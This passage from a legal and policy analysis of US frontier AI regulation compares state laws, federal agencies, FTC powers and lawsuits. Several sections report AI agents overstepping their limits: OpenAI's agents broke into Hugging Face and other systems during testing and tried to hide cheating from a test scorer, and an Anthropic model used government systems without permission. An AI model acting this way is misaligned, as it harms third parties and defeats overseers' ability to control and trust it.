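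| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
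| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the states' attorneys general can sue for these penalties, and they can sue only large developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report an incident, but it would face no fine under these laws for hiding one. The fines are also small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the FRONTIER Act in Congress would allow $1 million per violation per day.

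### The first test in California

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did try to hide their cheating from the test's scorer, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this did not show a higher risk of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

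California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was hurt in those incidents, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report only the ones that met the law's narrow test for deception.

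The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other laws, so SB 53 could still matter to the case. Some of the alleged conduct, such as misleading the public about safeguards, resembles what SB 53 forbids. But Bonta could probably have brought a similar suit without a frontier AI law.

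### Why three states may be enough

State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. A developer could avoid these states' rules by leaving, but it would give up much of its revenue. Many leading developers are also based in California, which produces 14.5% of the country's economic output, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?*.

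Frontier safety rules are also harder to confine to one state than privacy rights. A company can offer data deletion only to Californians, but it would make little sense to train separate models for Illinois and Indiana. Once it publishes a model's test results, people everywhere can read them. One state's frontier law can therefore affect the model that the whole country uses, without the state-by-state adoption that privacy protections needed.

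Lawyers who advise AI companies already describe the three laws as a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law helped create a "de facto national compliance standard." Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework."

State laws can fill the gap only for developers that want to do business in the states that pass them. A foreign company with no American offices or customers could post a powerful model online for anyone to download and have little reason to fear a fine from New York.

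### What states cannot do

State officials generally cannot see classified intelligence, so they would have to depend on federal officials if a foreign government were planning to steal a model or if a test required secret knowledge of nuclear weapons. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five major developers to test models before release, including for national security risks. California's emergency office, by contrast, receives summaries that companies write about themselves.

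States also cannot control exports, because foreign trade is a federal power. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government ordered limits on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. California could not have issued that order, even though Anthropic is based there.

A state could open its own testing center, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff and could not compel federal laboratories to help. States also have little say over military uses. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

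None of the three laws lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model. The reason is mostly political. A state could try to claim that power, but California's governor vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### The Trump administration's campaign against state laws

Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, so President Trump's December 2025 executive order tried to pressure states indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and told agencies to consider withholding some federal money, including broadband grants, from states with "onerous" ones.

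The threat to funding is legally doubtful. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency generally needs permission from Congress to attach new conditions to a grant. Ted Cruz tried to get that permission for broadband money in 2025, before the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill.

States kept legislating after the order, and Hochul and Pritzker both signed frontier laws. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

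Colorado did retreat, but from a different kind of law, a 2024 act on AI that discriminates in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. The state then repealed it. The lawsuit may have hurried the decision, but Colorado's governor had wanted changes since signing the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July 2026 still named the act as a target.

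California has fared better so far. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the state's law on disclosing training data, which xAI had also challenged. As of December 5, 2026, no court is known to have blocked any of the three frontier safety laws.

### Pigs, AI and interstate commerce

Opponents of the frontier laws could argue in court that the laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not favor their own businesses over outsiders or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify.

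In 2023 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Pork producers argued that this let California dictate farming practices in other states, since it imports nearly all its pork. The Court ruled against them, holding that a law is not invalid just because it affects business elsewhere, as long as it treats local and outside companies alike.

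The three frontier laws seem fairly safe under this ruling. They apply the same rules to a developer in San Francisco as to one in Seattle, and they mostly require documents, which cost much less than rebuilding a farm. New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

But the producers lost by only 5 votes to 4, and most of the justices still accepted that a court could strike down a law that imposed excessive burdens. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier called it a "false impression" that confused court decisions had relaxed the constitutional limits on states. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Adam Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on everyone else.

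That is a reasonable democratic objection even if it fails in court. A voter in Ohio has no say over California's legislature but uses models that follow its rules. But Congress, where Ohio voters are represented, could replace those rules with federal ones and has not done so.

### How much of a patchwork is it?

State frontier AI laws differ in places but don't seem to conflict, although opponents often say that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's definition uses nearly the same words.

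*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, gives more weight to the differences between the state laws and calls New York's 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's 15 days. But a developer that reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours can meet every deadline. It can also hire an auditor for Illinois and register in New York without breaking California's law. Only large developers bear the added cost of the audit and registration.

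The three states have also made it easy for a federal reporting rule to replace theirs, because each law gives state officials a way to accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York would still want copies of the reports. If companies mainly wanted to avoid reporting the same incident several times, Congress could solve that without banning stricter state laws.

Even some skeptics of regulation favor mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

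The patchwork argument is stronger when applied to future state laws. New York's office could add its own requirements, and a pending Michigan bill uses different cost thresholds. In California, Bonta and a state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits," according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). A company can file the same report with three states on different days without much trouble, but if one state limited how fast it could develop its models, that limit would in effect apply nationwide.

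## Can federal agencies and the White House fill the gap?

Unlike states, federal officials can control exports and see classified intelligence. President Trump has suggested that they already have all the authority they need. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote in September 2026, according to Roll Call. Much of that power comes from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and each new president can use it differently.

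### How the FTC became the privacy regulator

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and gave it power over "unfair or deceptive" practices in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

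When websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, the FTC treated a company's violation of its own policy as deception. It brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against the web hosting company GeoCities. No other agency had general authority over companies' use of personal data, so the FTC became the default regulator. But a company could reduce its risk of an FTC case by promising little, much as a frontier developer can reduce its risk under California's law.

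The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It usually negotiates an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook paid nothing, but agreed to an order that barred it from misleading users about privacy and required regular outside assessments for 20 years.

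After the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, the FTC investigated whether Facebook had violated the order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, far more than any earlier privacy penalty. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter.

The commission approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two. The two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, objected that Facebook could still largely decide how much data to collect. The penalty equaled about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year and came eight years after the first complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to be under FTC orders, so a first settlement with either might bring new duties but no fine, as Facebook's first settlement did.

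### The privacy rule that the FTC never wrote

The FTC needed a general rule to set standards for companies that had made no promises. In August 2022, a few weeks after a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the agency asked the public 95 questions about "commercial surveillance" and data security. It received more than 11,000 comments but never proposed a rule, and it did not continue the effort after its chair, Lina Khan, left in early 2025.

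A 1975 law makes such rules slow to write. The FTC must show that a practice is widespread and let interested parties request a hearing, where they may be able to cross-examine witnesses. Congress added more steps in 1980, after the agency tried to restrict television advertising to children. The legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers found that rules made this way took more than five years on average, longer than a presidential term. COPPA's rule took only a year because Congress had told the FTC what to regulate and let it use a simpler procedure.

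### Net neutrality

Even a finished rule may not last. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or favor particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose it fully only if broadband counts as a "telecommunications service," like phone service, under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. If broadband counts as an "information service," the FCC has much less power over it.

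The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 under President Obama, repealed them in 2017 under President Trump and adopted them again in 2024 under President Biden, each time by a 3–2 vote. Courts upheld the 2015 rules and most of the repeal, although the FCC had based them on opposite readings of the same law. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, and they found both readings reasonable.

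The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied that standard to broadband, ruled that it is an information service and struck down the 2024 rules.

*Loper Bright* may stop the FCC from changing its position with each president, but it makes it harder for any agency to stretch an old law to cover AI. The ruling would be less of a problem for a new AI law, because Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" testing standards.

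California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the courts let it stand, so the state's rules have outlasted both sets of federal rules.

### Biden's reporting requirement

In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model from theft. The order did not let the government stop a model's release, and it did not require companies to publish their reports.

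Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring these reports, a much shorter deadline than CISA had for its cyberattack rule. The department proposed a lasting rule on quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Critics argued that Congress had not meant the 1950 law for routine oversight of AI, and *Loper Bright* would have made that argument easier to win in court. The order's 10^26 threshold survives in the three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act.

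### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration also set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and kept the testing program. Google, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. NIST says the center has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

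Voluntary testing continued after the change of president that ended the mandatory reports. Companies have reasons to take part, since government experts can check for dangers that involve classified knowledge. But the center cannot make a company submit a model, fix a problem or delay a release, which is why some members of Congress want to put testing into law. The center has published some results, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, but there is no guarantee that it will publish the rest.

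### A private rulebook and a public pledge

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. That August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the government would deal with frontier models. The meeting produced a voluntary framework, but the government did not publish it, which displeased smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

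The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system that Congress never authorized. It says the White House decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it.

The government can pressure a company that refuses. It is a large customer, and in May it made agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified military networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It can also restrict foreigners' access to a model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. But outsiders cannot read the framework, so they cannot tell how much it controls. If the think tank is right, developers have less protection from arbitrary decisions now than they would under the FRONTIER Act, which would limit when officials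 could halt a model.

The White House made a second arrangement more openly. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its standards are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

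The accord could have some indirect legal force. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but secretly skipped the audits, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving customers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

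Five days later, the task force told AI companies that they must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had used government systems without permission during testing. The model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The department did not process any of them.

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force called reporting "not optional" without saying how it would enforce the demand or what penalties companies might face. The White House cannot create a fine by statement alone and would need an existing law that allowed one. A company might still comply to protect its government contracts, and Anthropic had come forward before the task force made its demand.

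The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks, and one of its leaders, Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

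### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC can demand evidence with more legal force. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began over the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

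If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. But the FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case. It sent OpenAI an earlier demand for documents in 2023, and no public case is known to have followed.

A deception case would be easier for the FTC to bring than an unfairness case. If OpenAI had told customers that it always used its normal safeguards, for example, the FTC could sue because the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in ran without them. But if a developer had made no such claim, the agency would have to show that the developer's conduct was unfair, which requires actual or likely injury to consumers. In a 2016 preliminary ruling on a data security case, a federal appeals court said that "likely" does not cover a low-probability harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance that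 a model would help someone start a pandemic might therefore fall outside the law, though frontier safety rules exist largely to prevent such disasters.

If the investigation ends in a settlement, the FTC could require a company to run a safety program and hire outside auditors for 20 years. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. A settlement order would apply only to the company that signed it, and later commissioners could cancel it. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after Trump directed the agency in his AI plan to review orders that burdened AI innovation.

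| Federal action | What it can compel | What it can only request | Can the public see it? | How easily can the next president end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Changes to a model | The order, but not companies' reports | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| NIST testing agreements | Nothing | Access to models, fixes and delays | Some results | Easily, though they survived one change of president |
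| August 2026 framework | Nothing by itself | Cooperation before release | No | Easily |
| September 2026 accord | Nothing | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Mostly its general terms | Easily |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing under its own authority | Incident reports and repairs | Its statements; reports may stay private | Easily |
| FTC investigation | Documents and testimony, with a court's help | Voluntary changes before a settlement or ruling | Little, unless it brings a case | Fairly easily, by replacing commissioners |

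### A commission the president controls

Congress designed the FTC to be somewhat independent of the president. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump claimed none of these when he fired the two Democratic commissioners. One of them, Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will.

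Presidents already had much influence over the FTC. They could choose its chair from among the commissioners, and the old chair customarily resigned, so control usually passed to the new president's party within months. Now a president can also remove commissioners from the other party. Those commissioners see the evidence in a case and can object publicly, as Slaughter and Chopra did over Facebook.

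For AI companies, the ruling makes it harder to separate law enforcement from the president's wishes. Ferguson leads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic, and helps lead the president's AI task force. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI too, so the investigation is weak evidence that the agency has singled Anthropic out. But a commissioner who wanted to drop the case, or to pursue one against a company the president favored, could now lose their job.

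The same problem would affect a new AI regulator. Congress can probably no longer bar the president from firing without cause the members of a commission that writes rules and sues companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld such protection for Federal Reserve governors on the day it decided *Slaughter*, but it relied on the Federal Reserve's distinctive history, which an AI commission would not share.

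Congress could instead require a supermajority of commissioners to approve each action, so that the president's party could not act alone. That might also stop the agency from acting quickly against a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act gives emergency power only to the commerce secretary, but the president could fire a secretary who refused to use it.

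## Can the courts fill the gap?

Judges keep their jobs when a new president takes office, and people harmed by a company can sue it without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. In 2026, lawsuits won changes to Facebook and Instagram like those senators had sought since 2022. But courts have also blocked many state technology laws, and an AI safety law could face the same challenges.

### Suing over design

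Most of these lawsuits use two long-standing kinds of claim, negligence and product liability. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that a product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. Many states don't require proof of carelessness for some product liability claims. If a ladder's hinge tends to slip, someone who falls may be able to sue even if the maker tested the ladder carefully.

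Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what users post, blocked many such claims. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a man's suit against the dating app Grindr. His former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the app to send hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace. The man argued that the app's design was defective, but the court held that his claims depended on what another user had posted.

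A case against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, showed a way round this. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100, and that Snap knew this. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the parents sue because they objected to a feature that Snap had built, not to anyone's post. The filter was just as dangerous whether or not anyone saw the resulting picture.

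### The trials against Meta and YouTube

Thousands of young people and their families have since used the same approach against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

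Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay to avoid Section 230. Design is harder to separate from content here than it was with Snap's speed filter, because autoplay would keep few people watching if the videos were dull. If the appeals court decides that the videos caused the harm, it could overturn the verdict.

Kaley's case was a bellwether, an early trial that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. The next bellwether, involving two teenagers, ended without a verdict. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, followed days later. The terms are confidential. The teenagers' trial lawyer, Mark Lanier, said children need design changes, "not case-by-case patches," according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction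 Claims* (2026).

States have won more. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jurors found that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, comparing the platforms' harm to children with factory pollution. He also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and put warnings on its platforms.

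The New Mexico order has large gaps. It applies only in that state and gives Meta no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal. Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms because Meta's competitors also use them, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage (ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026)). The two penalties total $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion. Investors seemed unconcerned by them, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

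A larger case went to trial in Oakland that month. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer protection claims against Meta, as Bansal (2026) explained in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*. About a week after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle with nearly every state. Subject to the court's approval, it would also have to:

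- limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block overnight use, unless a parent lifts the restrictions;
- hide like counts from them and let them choose a feed without personalized recommendations;
- pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms accepted similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). About 30% of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying a matching sum, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. These conditions are meant to address the problem that stopped Biedscheid, which is that a court can bind only the companies in front of it, while a statute could bind the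 whole industry.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the chatbot, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, much as it protects song lyrics.

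In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so developers still have a free speech argument even if a chatbot has no such rights of its own.

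Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides.

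In a December 2025 suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. OpenAI can argue that Adam Raine agreed to its terms, but Adams was not the user and had no agreement with the company. Most victims of a large AI disaster would also have no agreement with the developer.

### California's case against OpenAI

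In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit, now before San Francisco Superior Court, concerns how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably threaten the health or safety of a whole community. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

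The state also wants civil penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of a million misled customers counted as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, far above the $1 million per violation in California's frontier safety law.

The nuisance claim could reach further than a private lawsuit because the state doesn't have to wait for someone to suffer a particular injury. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments." It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other systems, including foreign governments' health databases.

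OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. If a judge believes the danger has passed, the case for a court order weakens, though the state could still seek penalties for past deception.

Past nuisance cases have had mixed results. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers in 2000 and won a $1.15 billion judgment, but an appeals court narrowed it and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's case was less than three weeks old on December 5, and the court had not ruled on either of his theories. If it moves as slowly as the paint case, developers will release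 several generations of AI models before it ends.

### Can lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if they expect to pay for the harm they risk. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would gain from any effective precaution costing less than that. But if the company is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million on a precaution.

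Insurance could reduce this problem. An insurer that had to cover damage beyond the developer's assets would want to inspect the developer's security and charge more for risky models. The government already requires nuclear plant operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, although Congress capped their liability in return. AI insurance would be harder to price because insurers have no record of catastrophic AI losses. In late 2025 some large insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Developers are therefore unlikely to buy enough coverage unless a law requires it.

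The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses. In the example above, $900 million of the expected harm is beyond the company's ability to pay. If the same carelessness also had a one-in-ten chance of causing a small incident, $9 billion in punitive damages for that incident would restore the missing incentive, since a tenth of $9 billion is $900 million.

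Current law would rarely allow such an award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the plaintiff's actual losses, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. In a more favorable 1993 decision, the Court upheld a $10 million award for only $19,000 in actual losses, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But that was still potential harm to one plaintiff. If cleaning up after a break-in cost a company $1 million, a $9 billion award to deter a pandemic would have little chance on appeal, so a legislature would probably have to authorize the penalty.

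Causation would also be hard to prove after some disasters. A terrorist who made a pathogen might have used two companies' models, a textbook and some university training. Each developer could argue that the terrorist's other sources were enough, or that the crime was the terrorist's responsibility. Investigators can more easily trace an agent that breaks into a computer on its own, because they can use logs to see what it did, as happened at Hugging Face. Even then, many victims might recover nothing, because courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a gas leak drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they lost.

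Supporters of liability answer that lawsuits compensate victims and also bring out evidence. A plaintiff can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which may reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. At the Oakland trial, for example, a former Meta engineering director testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. But the settlement ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg's expected testimony, and confidential settlements can keep evidence from the public permanently.

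A court can also order changes before anyone is hurt, as California wants. This is the best reply to the complaint that lawsuits come too late, but such an order still depends on an official or plaintiff learning of the danger. Bonta sued four months after an attack that Hugging Face had made public. If the agents had done nothing outside OpenAI's systems, he might never have had a case.

Negligence law already applied to OpenAI when it tested its agents without its usual safeguards, and it didn't prevent the test. Liability may still have prevented other accidents, which nobody can count. But it works best on harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, and the disasters that frontier safety bills address may be none of these. Lawsuits could support a testing or reporting law by punishing companies that ignore what the tests find, but they are a poor substitute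 for the tests.

### Courts also remove rules

Technology companies go to court too, usually to argue that a law violates the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. By the end of 2025 federal judges in Arkansas, Ohio, Georgia and elsewhere had blocked state laws requiring social media companies to check users' ages or get parents' consent.

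Courts have let states enforce other age-verification laws. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. In August it let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while a challenge continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce a similar law.

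California's disclosure laws are closer to frontier AI rules. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, and California agreed not to enforce that part of the law. The same court blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. Those assessments were confidential, so keeping an AI company's reports from the public would not necessarily protect a law from the same challenge.

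AI safety rules have a better defense, because a model's ability to help make a pathogen is more a question of fact than what counts as hate speech. Courts are also fairly lenient when a law makes a business disclose plain facts about its products. Still, some parts of an AI law would be riskier than others:

| Part of an AI law | Main legal question | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Are the required facts clear and uncontroversial? | Low |
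| Securing models and giving testers access | Does the rule regulate conduct instead of speech? | Low |
| Publishing risk assessments and safety frameworks | Must the company give opinions on disputed questions? | Moderate |
| Blocking a model's release | Is publishing a model a form of speech? | Uncertain, and highest for models anyone can download |
| Limiting what a model tells users | Is the output speech, and does the rule depend on its content? | High |

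The question of whether the government can block a release goes back to the encryption dispute. In 1999 an appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a license to publish it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its export rules before a new decision. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are less like speech than source code is, because people can't read them, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

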